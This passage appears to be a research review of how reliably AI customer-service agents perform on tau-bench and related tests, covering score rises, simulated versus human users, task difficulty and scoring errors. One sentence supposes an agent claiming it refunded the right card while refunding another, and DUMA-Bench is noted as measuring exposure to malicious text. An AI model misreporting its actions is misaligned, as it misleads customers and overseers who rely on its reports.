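Leading models closed most of the telecom gap within months. In June 2025, Barres and colleagues published a best telecom score of 49%. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 96.7% for GPT-5, and that December *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 98.7% for its successor. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 99.25% over five trials, or about four failures in 570 runs, which implies a pass^4 of at least 97%.

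| Model | Score published | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | June 2025 | 74% | 34% |
| o3 | August 2025 | 80.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 81.1% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 86.8% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 86.2% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 82.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 91.9% | 99.3% |

For these models, telecom went from the hardest domain to an easier one than retail. Not all models score as high, though. The 30 models on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page, which collects developers' own scores, average 78.6%.

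The test conditions changed along with the models. OpenAI added a short, "generally helpful" instruction to GPT-5.2's system prompt for telecom. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes larger changes: Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, the agent's prompt included advice about its known failures, and the telecom user's prompt included an addition to stop the user from ending conversations incorrectly. *InfoPO* (2026), a study of how to train agents that work with users, addressed the same fault by rewriting the simulated telecom user's instructions after analysing failures. Its version tells the user, for example, not to stop at a "good" connection speed if the goal is an "excellent" one.

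Changes of this kind can matter a great deal. If 6% of conversations contained an error that made success impossible, as in the 2025 sample, even a perfect agent would score only about 94%. The sample was small, so the true limit could be between about 83% and 99%. The UniACE comparison suggests that the scaffold may matter too.

Better test conditions can't explain most of the rise, however. Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 and the newer Sonnet 4.5 with the same simulated user and prompt additions, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 26.5 points higher.

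### General skill, similar training or an easy user

The rise was concentrated in telecom. From o3 to GPT-5, the telecom score rose by 38.5 points, while retail rose by 0.9 and airline fell by 2.2. From Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.5, telecom rose by 26.5 points and retail fell by 0.6. A general improvement in serving customers should have raised the retail scores too.

One possible reason is that telecom scores had more room to rise. The retail and airline tasks contain errors that limit scores, whereas a program has checked every telecom solution. But Opus 4.6 later reached 91.9% on retail, so the limit there is probably well above GPT-5's 81%. Another possibility is that the newer models learned a skill that only the telecom tasks test, such as following a long diagnosis without giving up.

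They may also have trained on similar tasks. The public generator can produce 2,171 telecom tasks besides the 114 in the test, all built from the same faults and each with an automatic check that could serve as a reward. Researchers openly train agents this way. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) trains an agent in a dual-control environment and takes the reward from the benchmark's own checker. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) trains on the public dataset AReaL and then tests on τ²-bench, including telecom. AReaL-SEA, a related public collection described in *SENTINEL* (2026), consists of synthetic tool-use conversations, each with a program to check the outcome. For the single-control domains, *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) names two public datasets, APIGen-MT and Simia-Tau, generated inside τ-bench's own airline and retail environments.

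None of this shows that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on telecom tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 system card describes how the company removes test material from training data, for instance by dropping documents that share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test. This filter would catch many copies of the 114 tasks, but it isn't designed to catch training on new tasks of the same kind. Anthropic also acknowledges that some test material, such as rephrased mathematics questions, remained in the training data.

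Results from smaller models fit this explanation but don't prove it. In August 2025, size seemed to matter, since GPT-5 mini scored 74.1% and GPT-5 nano 35.5%. By November 2026, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 were tied for the top score, 99.1%, on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, which reports independent runs. GLM-4.7-Flash followed with 98.8%. Judging by its name, JT-35B-Flash has 35 billion parameters, and a model that small is unlikely to be the best agent in general. It may have had training that suited these tasks, or the test may no longer separate good agents from excellent ones.

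Scores could also be high because the simulated customer is unusually easy to help. It does what the agent asks, one step at a time, and has only one phone with a fixed set of faults. Because the score depends on the final state, the agent would also pass if the simulated customer ignored its instructions and repaired the phone unprompted. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) used only retail tasks so that success would reflect the agent's actions rather than the customer's.

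The choice of model to simulate the user can change whether one agent design appears better than another. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of agents on τ²-bench. In one combination of model and domain, the team beat the single agent by 10 points when GPT-4.1 played the user, but the two tied when GPT-5.2 did.

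All three probably contribute. The comparison between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 shows a real gain in ability on these tasks, and corrected simulators removed some failures that the agent did not cause. It is unknown how far the gain extends to unfamiliar devices and less cooperative users, since the telecom tests use only one mock phone.

### Newer tests and repeated ablations

Repeating the original ablation with the strongest models would now show very little. Claude Opus 4.6 fails only 0.75% of telecom runs in dual control, so removing the user could raise its success rate by at most 0.75 points. For these tasks and this simulated user, the fall of 18 to 25 points has nearly disappeared. Researchers need tasks that the strongest agents fail more often to find out whether dual control still makes them less reliable.

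*DUMA-Bench* (2026) comes closest to repeating the ablation. It runs agents alone and with a simulated user, but it measures security, including whether malicious text can reach the agent through the conversation. A difference between the two modes would therefore show how exposed an agent is to attack rather than how well it copes with an honest customer.

Some newer work also uses "dual control" more loosely. DUMA-Bench's formal description gives the agent tools but limits the user to sending messages, which would count as single control by the definition used here. *MM-tau-p²* (2026), which adds speech and users with different levels of expertise, describes a user who may correct the agent, leave out information or introduce new demands. These behaviours make a conversation harder whether or not the user has tools. Such tests can show the effect of user actions only if the user can change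 the system directly.

Yang and Shi studied a different way of dividing control. In their team, one agent talked to the customer and planned, a second made all the tool calls, and a third advised on policy. All three used the same model. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than a single agent (95% interval: 12 to 44). It did worse in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other.

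Part of this loss came from a limit on how much text the team could generate. When Yang and Shi lifted the limit in two cases where earlier research predicted that a team would help, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Communication within the team also failed. The planning agent never saw the exact format of the tools, and when it ordered a change to data, the second agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. A support agent has a similar problem when it guides a customer through menus it can't see. But the models were fairly small, and only one of the three domains gave the customer tools, so the study is indirect evidence about dual control.

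*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) provides tasks better suited to a new ablation. It introduces τᶜ-Bench, a set of newly generated telecom, retail and airline tasks meant to be harder and to cover more of the tools, and tests six agents, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with two different simulated users. The telecom tasks could show whether a model that scores 98% on the original 114 tasks has learned to diagnose the phone or has only learned the usual combinations of faults. Because they use the same phone, they can't test whether an agent could guide someone through an unfamiliar device. Running them with no user, with a user who only talks and with a user who also acts would separate the drop in reliability caused by conversation from the drop caused by dual control.

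## Comparisons across task length and difficulty

In the telecom tests of dual control, agents solved fewer tasks as the number of required actions rose, with or without a user. Such results show that agents do worse on harder tasks, but not that a changed environment reduces their success by a larger proportion on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Suppose the online shop's agent completes 90% of simple returns and 60% of requests that combine a return, an exchange and a new address. After an engineer renames a database field, it completes 72% of the simple returns, which is 80% of its baseline. If it completes 48% of the combined requests, that is also 80% of its baseline, so difficulty has not affected its robustness. If it completes only 30%, that is half its baseline, so difficulty has made the fall larger.

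Reliability could fall more on harder tasks because longer tasks usually involve more tool calls, which expose the agent to more faults. The pⁿ calculation therefore predicts a worse ratio for longer tasks when a change affects every step. The agent could also be less likely to recover from each fault on a harder task because it has more to keep track of.

### Robustness across GAIA's difficulty levels

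GAIA's Level 1 questions take one or two steps, Level 2 questions take three to five, and Level 3 questions take six or more and require several tools. Rabanser and colleagues found that every model they tested lost accuracy at the higher levels, but robustness did not vary systematically with difficulty. Under faults and new formats, most models kept about the same share of their baseline accuracy at every level. The researchers suggest that robustness may depend more on a model's architecture or training than on how well it reasons about a particular task.

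This is the most direct evidence against the idea that difficulty enlarges the fall. However, an error probably reached the agent on only about 2% of its calls, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Suppose an agent makes five calls on an easy question and thirty on a hard one, with baseline success rates of 80% and 50%. Suppose also that errors make it fail in 20% of the affected runs that it would otherwise have completed. It would meet an error in 10% of easy runs and 47% of hard ones, so its robustness ratios would be 0.98 and 0.91.

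This agent would lose about 2 percentage points on easy questions and 5 on hard ones. With moderate variation between runs, that 3-point difference would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, even if each level contained a third of the 165 questions and the agent attempted each question five times. Averaging over all fifteen models would be more precise, but Rabanser and colleagues describe the levels model by model. Most models also had high ratios under faults and new formats, so there was only a small fall for difficulty to enlarge.

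Rewording is a better test because it lowered success more and because every run used a reworded question, regardless of the number of calls. Robustness to rewording varied more across the difficulty levels, but the researchers found no clear trend. This is evidence against a large effect of difficulty across all models. It is weaker evidence against a small effect, because some rewordings revealed an intermediate answer, and harder questions have more intermediate answers.

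Difficulty did make the agents' costs less predictable, even with nothing changed in the environment. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with resource consistency:

C_res = e^(−average CV)

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of a cost across repeated runs divided by its mean. The score is based on the average CV across costs such as money, time and calls. An average CV of 20% gives a score of 0.82, and one of 50% gives 0.61. Most models scored worse on harder questions, and Gemini and many Claude models also took far more actions on them. A company's bills could therefore become erratic as tasks get harder, even if its agent keeps the same share of its success when tools fail.

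### A customer-service task with 698 documents

Customer-service tasks become much harder when the agent has to find the rules and tools for itself. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench with a banking domain, τ-Banking, whose policies and product details are spread over 698 documents. On average, each of its 97 tasks requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use 51 others only after finding them in the documents.

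In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to resolve the dispute first. Many agents instead handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

The researchers gave agents the same tasks with different access to the documents. The table shows success on a single try.

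| Access to the documents | GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the necessary documents, in the prompt | 32.7% | 39.7% | 33.3% |
| Search with command-line tools | 25.5% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Search by meaning (better of two versions) | 24.7% | 19.6% | 12.9% |
| All 698 documents, in the prompt | about 12% | – | about 12% |

Agents averaged about 2% without any documents, so they could rarely guess the bank's rules. The best pass^4 (success on all four tries) with search was 13.4%.

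More than 60% of attempts still failed when the researchers supplied the right documents, so search was not the only difficulty. The researchers had language models explain the failed runs, then grouped the explanations. About 23% of failures involved inefficient search or unwarranted assumptions, 14.5% involved products and policies that affect each other, and 5% involved doing things in the wrong order. In another 4%, the agent believed a customer's claim without checking it. The simulated customer caused few failures, making critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations that two annotators reviewed.

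Scores have since risen. Sierra, which develops the benchmark, listed GPT-5.5 first on its *τ-knowledge* page, with 37.4% of tasks solved on one try and 20.6% solved on all four tries. The four-try score is about 1.5 times the best launch result of 13.4%, which came from a different search method. Sierra describes it as more than double the launch score, using a 9.3% result for comparison. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2.

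By the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These scores differ by less than one task. All three are higher than the score of the best model at the benchmark's launch, even when that model was given the right documents, so the apparent ceiling near 40% was due to the limits of early 2026 models rather than the tasks.

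These results are strong evidence that harder tasks lower success, since leading models score above 80% in τ-bench's older domains. They don't show whether a changed environment lowers success more on harder tasks, because nobody renamed fields or made tools fail in τ-Banking. Researchers could partly answer this with the existing runs by sorting the 97 tasks by the number of tool calls they require and checking whether having to search reduces success by a larger proportion on the longer tasks.

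### Task length and messiness

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a METR 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that it completes tasks of that length half the time. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few tasks hard enough to measure the model precisely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above 16 hours from those tasks were unreliable.

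In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

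The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons also depend on choices in the analysis, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20% when METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake.

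Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Comparing robustness on 3-minute and 30-minute tasks would therefore barely test the effect of difficulty. Tasks of similar length can also differ greatly in difficulty. According to METR, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never completed another third and sometimes completed the rest.

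In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Kwa and colleagues, METR's researchers rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors meant to capture what else makes realistic work hard, such as whether the task is novel, limits the agent's resources or has a dynamic environment. Agents did much worse on the messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half, and argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are the most realistic. Those models are now far behind the best, but the tasks were not especially messy either, averaging about 3 of the 16 factors.

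Newer models still have trouble with work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One factor in the messiness score is a dynamic environment, but the score combines it with others, such as novelty, that simply make a task hard. Messy tasks also have no clean versions for comparison, so if an agent fails at one, the cause could be the changing conditions, the novelty, or both.

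### Long execution and an agent's own errors

An agent's own mistake and a faulty tool result both leave something wrong in the history. If wrong entries make later mistakes more likely, a disturbance should do more harm in a long task, where more steps remain after it. Sinha and colleagues tested part of this idea with their running-total task, where every step is equally hard and only the number of steps varies.

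Models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, though those with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy. Errors planted in the history lowered accuracy further, except in the Qwen3 models that reason before answering. These models may have worked out each turn from scratch, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

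Asking a model to recheck its earlier totals did not reliably help, and some models made new mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns from the history worked better. That suits a running total, where only the latest number matters, but deleting the start of a conversation with a returns agent might remove the only mention of the item the customer wanted to return.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single response. In September 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. Large models that answered without reasoning failed when given more than six numbers.

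The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for runs in which earlier mistakes seemed to lead to more. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (an online-shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). But a hard task could cause both the early and later mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

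In the running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model adds the right number, even when the total it adds to is already wrong. A model whose step accuracy does not fall after an error can therefore still fail the task because of that error. To recover in a real task, an agent would have to notice the earlier mistake, which the experiment does not measure.

### Which parts of complexity researchers have varied

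A task's complexity includes at least the number of steps, the dependencies between them, the rules the agent has to apply and the information it has to find. Longer tasks usually have more of all four, so comparing short and long tasks can't show which one lowers reliability.

| Part of complexity | Closest experiment | Varied on its own? | Environment also changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Running totals | Yes | Only by planting errors in the history |
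| Dependencies | ToolMaze tasks with interlocking alternatives | No, they were also longer | Yes |
| Rules to apply | A more detailed policy in τ²-bench | No, it mainly spelled out procedures | No |
| Information to find | τ-Banking with the necessary documents or all of them | Mostly, but the prompt also became longer | No |

Task length depends on both the number of turns and the amount of work in each, and models respond differently to the balance between them. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions the same but divided them into more or fewer turns. Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with a medium number of medium-sized turns.

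Rewording harms agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench, which suggests that how tightly a task constrains the agent may also matter. Agents could therefore be more robust to rewording on a long task with a fixed procedure than on a short, open-ended one.

### A crossed design

Researchers could test whether reliability falls more on harder tasks by running easy and hard versions of the same tasks at several severities of change. The two versions should differ in only one respect. In the credit-limit task, for example, the hard version would keep the rule that a pending dispute blocks an increase, and the easy version would replace it with a rule of the same length that doesn't affect the order of the steps. The agent would need the same tool calls in both versions, but only the hard one would have this dependency between steps. In other pairs, the hard version could add irrelevant documents,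 more exceptions to a policy, or more accounts that need the same treatment.

Rabanser and colleagues defined three severities of format changes. The mild setting only renames fields and parameters. The medium setting, the only one they ran, also reformats dates and times and changes the structure of responses. The severe setting adds abbreviations such as `flt_no` for `flight_number`, rearranges nested data and inserts irrelevant text.

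For difficulty d and severity s, the robustness ratio is

R(d, s) = success at difficulty d under change s / success at difficulty d with no change

and the effect of difficulty on robustness is

I(s) = R(hard, s) / R(easy, s)

An I(s) of 1 means that difficulty does not affect the relative fall in success, and a value below 1 means that difficulty enlarges it. In the shop example, I(s) is 1 if success on the combined requests drops from 60% to 48%, and 0.63 if it drops to 30%. Researchers should choose this measure before they see the results, because the absolute drop can suggest the opposite effect. When I(s) is 1 in this example, the absolute drop is 6 points smaller on the combined requests than on the simple returns.

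Baseline scores should be well away from 0% and 100%. The original telecom tasks are now too easy for the strongest models, while τ-Banking leaves room for scores to rise or fall. Researchers should also choose tasks using one set of runs and measure the baseline on another. If they used the same runs for both and kept only tasks on which the agent did well, some of those successes would be luck, and its score would drop on later runs even if the environment didn't change.

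The experiment would use an easy and a hard version of each of 100 tasks. Each model would attempt every version ten times in the unchanged environment and ten times at each of three severities of change, for a total of 8,000 runs per model. If results varied moderately from run to run, the experiment would detect a 7-point difference between how far reliability falls on the easy and hard versions of these tasks about four times in five.

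A version of the experiment with tool failures should include two conditions, one where a fixed share of calls fails and one where exactly one call fails per run, at a comparable point in the task. If reliability falls more on hard tasks only when a fixed share of calls fails, the main problem is that hard tasks involve more failures, and more dependable tools or automatic retries would help. If it also falls more after a single failure, agents recover less well when the work is hard. A company would then have to test recovery on its hardest requests, because results from simple returns would overstate its agent's robustness.

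## Studies that replace simulated users with people

In the customer-service tests described so far, a language model usually plays the customer. If real customers behave differently, an agent's score may not reflect how well it serves them, even when its tools and data stay the same. Two studies from 2026 measured the difference by giving people the tasks that simulated customers normally perform.

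### The same 165 tasks with people and with models

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 US residents aged 18 to 80 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read a τ-bench instruction, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and then played that customer in a chat with an agent, which was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

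The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, and its highest success rate was 77.8%. The rate with people was 14 points lower than that (a robustness ratio of 0.82), which means the failure rate rose from 22% to 36%. Chance can't explain a gap this large, since the standard error of the success rate with people is about 2 points. But the typical gap is smaller, because this comparison uses the highest simulated rate.

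The study may also have left out some difficult customers. The researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role properly and answered the survey responsibly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, including six that a researcher would have accepted. The agent might have done worse with participants who read their instructions carelessly.

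### How people make the conversation harder

The researchers counted features of the customers' messages. The table compares people with the simulators for which the researchers give figures. The last row comes from a smaller comparison on 50 tasks.

| Behaviour | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
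| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that propose another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Share of all the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% (GPT-5-mini) |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o needed three turns and the person needed eight. With a person, the agent therefore has to ask for more information, interpret shorter answers and keep track of a longer conversation.

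People also reacted differently from simulated users when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent kept working on the wrong booking. The human customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong booking.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, but the researchers did not change one behaviour at a time, so the counts can't show which differences mattered. Politeness probably matters less than missing information. In the second human study, asking a simulated customer to be less polite lowered success from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of only three runs out of 90.

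### Human-like style and human-like results

Four of the 31 simulators were models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. The agent succeeded less often with these simulators than with people. The study's researchers attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following a complicated role, not to greater realism. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the customer, which left the agent without a request, such as a return, to complete.

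Making a simulated user write more like a person can also make success rates less realistic. The researchers told GPT-5-mini, acting as the user, to reveal details gradually, vary its tone, ask questions and show frustration. On 50 tasks, this reduced the share of polite messages from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people, and success rates with the simulator moved further from those with people.

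The full results for the 31 models show the same mismatch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved less like people than most general-purpose models did, yet its success rates across easy and hard tasks differed from the human rates only as much as two groups of participants differed from each other. GPT-5.1 reacted to problems much more like people did, but its success rates were about twice as far from the human rates as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were.

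*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations and reached a similar conclusion. It ranked simulation methods by how human their messages seemed and by how well they reproduced the agent's results with people, and the two rankings differed. Its own method, which derives personas from recorded conversations, matched the human results better than other persona-based methods. In research on search engines, *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.09) between a simulator's score on a common test of human-likeness and its ability to rank systems correctly.

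A simulated user that passes for human may still give the wrong success rate for an agent. *SWE-Together* (2026) reports that annotators comparing real and simulated users of coding agents mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That result is good evidence that the simulated messages looked realistic, but it doesn't show that agents would succeed equally often with real and simulated users.

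### Eighteen tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied fewer tasks but a wider range of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person attempted four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers chose the tasks by first having GPT-4o play both agent and customer, five times per task. They picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so average success with the simulated customer was 50% by design. With US participants it was 45.2%, only about 5 points lower, but this average combines larger rises and falls.

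To measure them, Seshadri and colleagues adapted expected calibration error, normally a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy:

ECE = sum over levels of w_i × |h_i − s_i|

Here h_i is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, s_i is the rate with simulated customers, and w_i is the share of human conversations at that level. An ECE of 0 means the two rates match at every level.

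On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 0% of the time with the simulated customer and 30.8% with US participants. Each difficulty level had about a sixth of the conversations, so this gap adds about 5.1 points to the expected calibration error (ECE). On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, which adds 3.5 points. The total ECE was 15.1 points. The published averages imply that the agent also did worse with people at the other four levels, by about 10 points on average.

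Some of this error would occur even if people and simulators behaved identically. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row and being placed in the 0% group. If the true success rates of tasks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average true rate of 14%, and tasks with three successes would average 57%. Chance could therefore explain nearly half of the difference at the hardest level but little of the difference at the 60% level. The evidence that simulators overestimate success on moderately hard tasks is stronger, but it comes from only three tasks.

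### Differences between groups of people

A single simulated customer can't represent everyone equally well. The US participants described themselves as either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the white participants and 39.4% with the Black participants. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but the second rate is based on only 22 participants.

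The reason is unclear. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, took a similar number of turns and used polite words about equally often. The agent called the right tool with the wrong arguments in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. This may mean it misunderstood the first group's requests more often, but the researchers did not test whether rewriting the same request in another dialect changes the outcome.

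Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Among people aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. Telling the simulator that it was a named person from Mumbai, Lagos or Nairobi brought its results closer to those of Indian participants, hardly changed the match for Nigerians and made it worse for Kenyans.

### The choice of simulator

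Results can differ as much between two simulators as between simulators and people. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and each of four models as the customer. Success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work with human help, GPT-4.1 solved between 26.7% and 40.0% of 60 tasks, depending on which of four models played the human.

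*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with emotional customers. On the same tasks, the agent GLM-5.3 succeeded 51.9% of the time when a Qwen model played the customer and 78.6% when GLM-5.2 did. This 27-point gap is nearly twice the 14-point gap between people and the most favourable simulator in the Carnegie Mellon study. A company that changes both its agent and its simulated customer therefore can't tell which caused a change in the score.

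### When the score and the customer disagree

After each conversation, the Carnegie Mellon participants said whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers often contradicted τ-bench's automatic score. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, about the same as the 67% for those it scored as passes. They judged the other 33% of passes unsuccessful or only partly successful.

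Both τ-bench and the participants can misjudge an agent. τ-bench fails an agent that solves the problem in an acceptable way its answer key doesn't list, and some of the keys are wrong. Participants can't see the database and will never receive the money, so they have no reason to complain if the agent says it has refunded the right card but has refunded another. The 33% may also include correct refusals, since participants could answer that the agent had failed to complete the task because of a policy it clearly explained.

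Disagreement of this kind can shrink, hide or even create a fall in reliability. Let t be the true success rate, a the chance that the score fails a real success, and b the chance that it passes a real failure. The measured success rate is

P = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

If a and b stay the same, P falls by 1 − a − b times the fall in t. With both error rates at 10%, a true fall from 90% to 72% would appear as a fall of 14.4 points instead of 18.

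About 315 of the 495 conversations passed and about 180 failed. If the customers' answers are taken as the truth, the reported percentages imply that a is about 38% and b about 66%. The multiplier is then close to zero, so the official score indicates almost nothing about how many customers felt that the agent had completed their task. The 14-point gap between people and the most favourable simulator is still a real difference in how often the database ended in the expected state, but it doesn't show that the share of satisfied customers fell by 14 points.

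The rate of scoring errors may also differ between people and simulators. A person who improvises may accept a reasonable solution that the answer key doesn't allow, while a simulator that follows its instructions closely reaches the expected one. The agent would then score lower with people even if it served both equally well. Researchers could check this by having independent reviewers with access to the database judge both kinds of conversation by the same rules.

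A language model's ratings of an agent are not a reliable substitute for the customer's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness more than a full point higher than people did on a three-option scale, but rated its task completion slightly lower.

### Role-play and other limits of the human studies

Participants in both studies acted out problems that someone else had written. This could make an agent look less reliable than it would be with real customers, who may explain themselves badly but are unlikely to forget which item they want to return. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. The customer was the main source of the failure in 62% of the human conversations and 40% of the simulated ones. Some people had misunderstood the task or followed only part of it.

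Role-play could also make the agent look more reliable. The instruction sheet states the goal and often gives an order number or email address, which real customers may not have. Participants are paid to finish, while a real customer can give up and call the shop. It is therefore unclear whether role-play makes the measured gap too large or too small.

Each main study used one agent, so neither shows whether replacing simulated users with people would change the ranking of different agents. The Carnegie Mellon researchers repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. The ranking of five simulators by similarity to people stayed largely the same, but no people took part in that test. Evidence from search systems is more encouraging but less direct, because the systems were ranked by judging documents rather than by holding conversations. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated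 searchers wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, yet the model's judgements of search results ranked systems in nearly the same order as official human assessments.

The Carnegie Mellon study covers 165 tasks but has only three human conversations for each, too few to tell which tasks people find especially difficult. The study by Seshadri and colleagues has about 50 US conversations per task but only 18 tasks, so its averages could change considerably with a different set of tasks.

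### Simulated difficult users

Researchers can also make simulated customers less cooperative, which is cheaper than recruiting people and lets them vary one behaviour at a time. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 234 tasks this way. A language model wrote one ideal version and six difficult versions of each customer's messages, for a total of 1,638 conversations. The table shows average success for five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

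| Customer's behaviour | Success | Ratio to ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 42.9% | – |
| Switches between goals | 39.3% | 0.92 |
| Is impatient or hostile | 38.1% | 0.89 |
| Adds irrelevant information | 35.9% | 0.84 |
| Makes contradictory demands | 33.7% | 0.79 |
| Mentions invented details | 31.8% | 0.74 |
| Leaves out necessary details | 23.5% | 0.55 |

Missing details did by far the most harm, which supports the idea that simulators make tasks easier by volunteering information. But the customers' messages were written in advance, so the simulated customer apparently couldn't answer questions about missing details, and the agent had to infer them from the conversation or the database. With a real customer, asking would often be the right response, so the benchmark probably overstates the harm.

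The average across all seven versions is also a poor forecast of performance with real users. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 1,000 real chatbot conversations, and it found difficult behaviour in 22.6% of them. With that share, the five models' average success would fall by 2 to 4 points, depending on how many of the difficult users left out details, compared with 8 points when all seven versions are weighted equally. However, a shop's customers may behave differently from people chatting with a general assistant.

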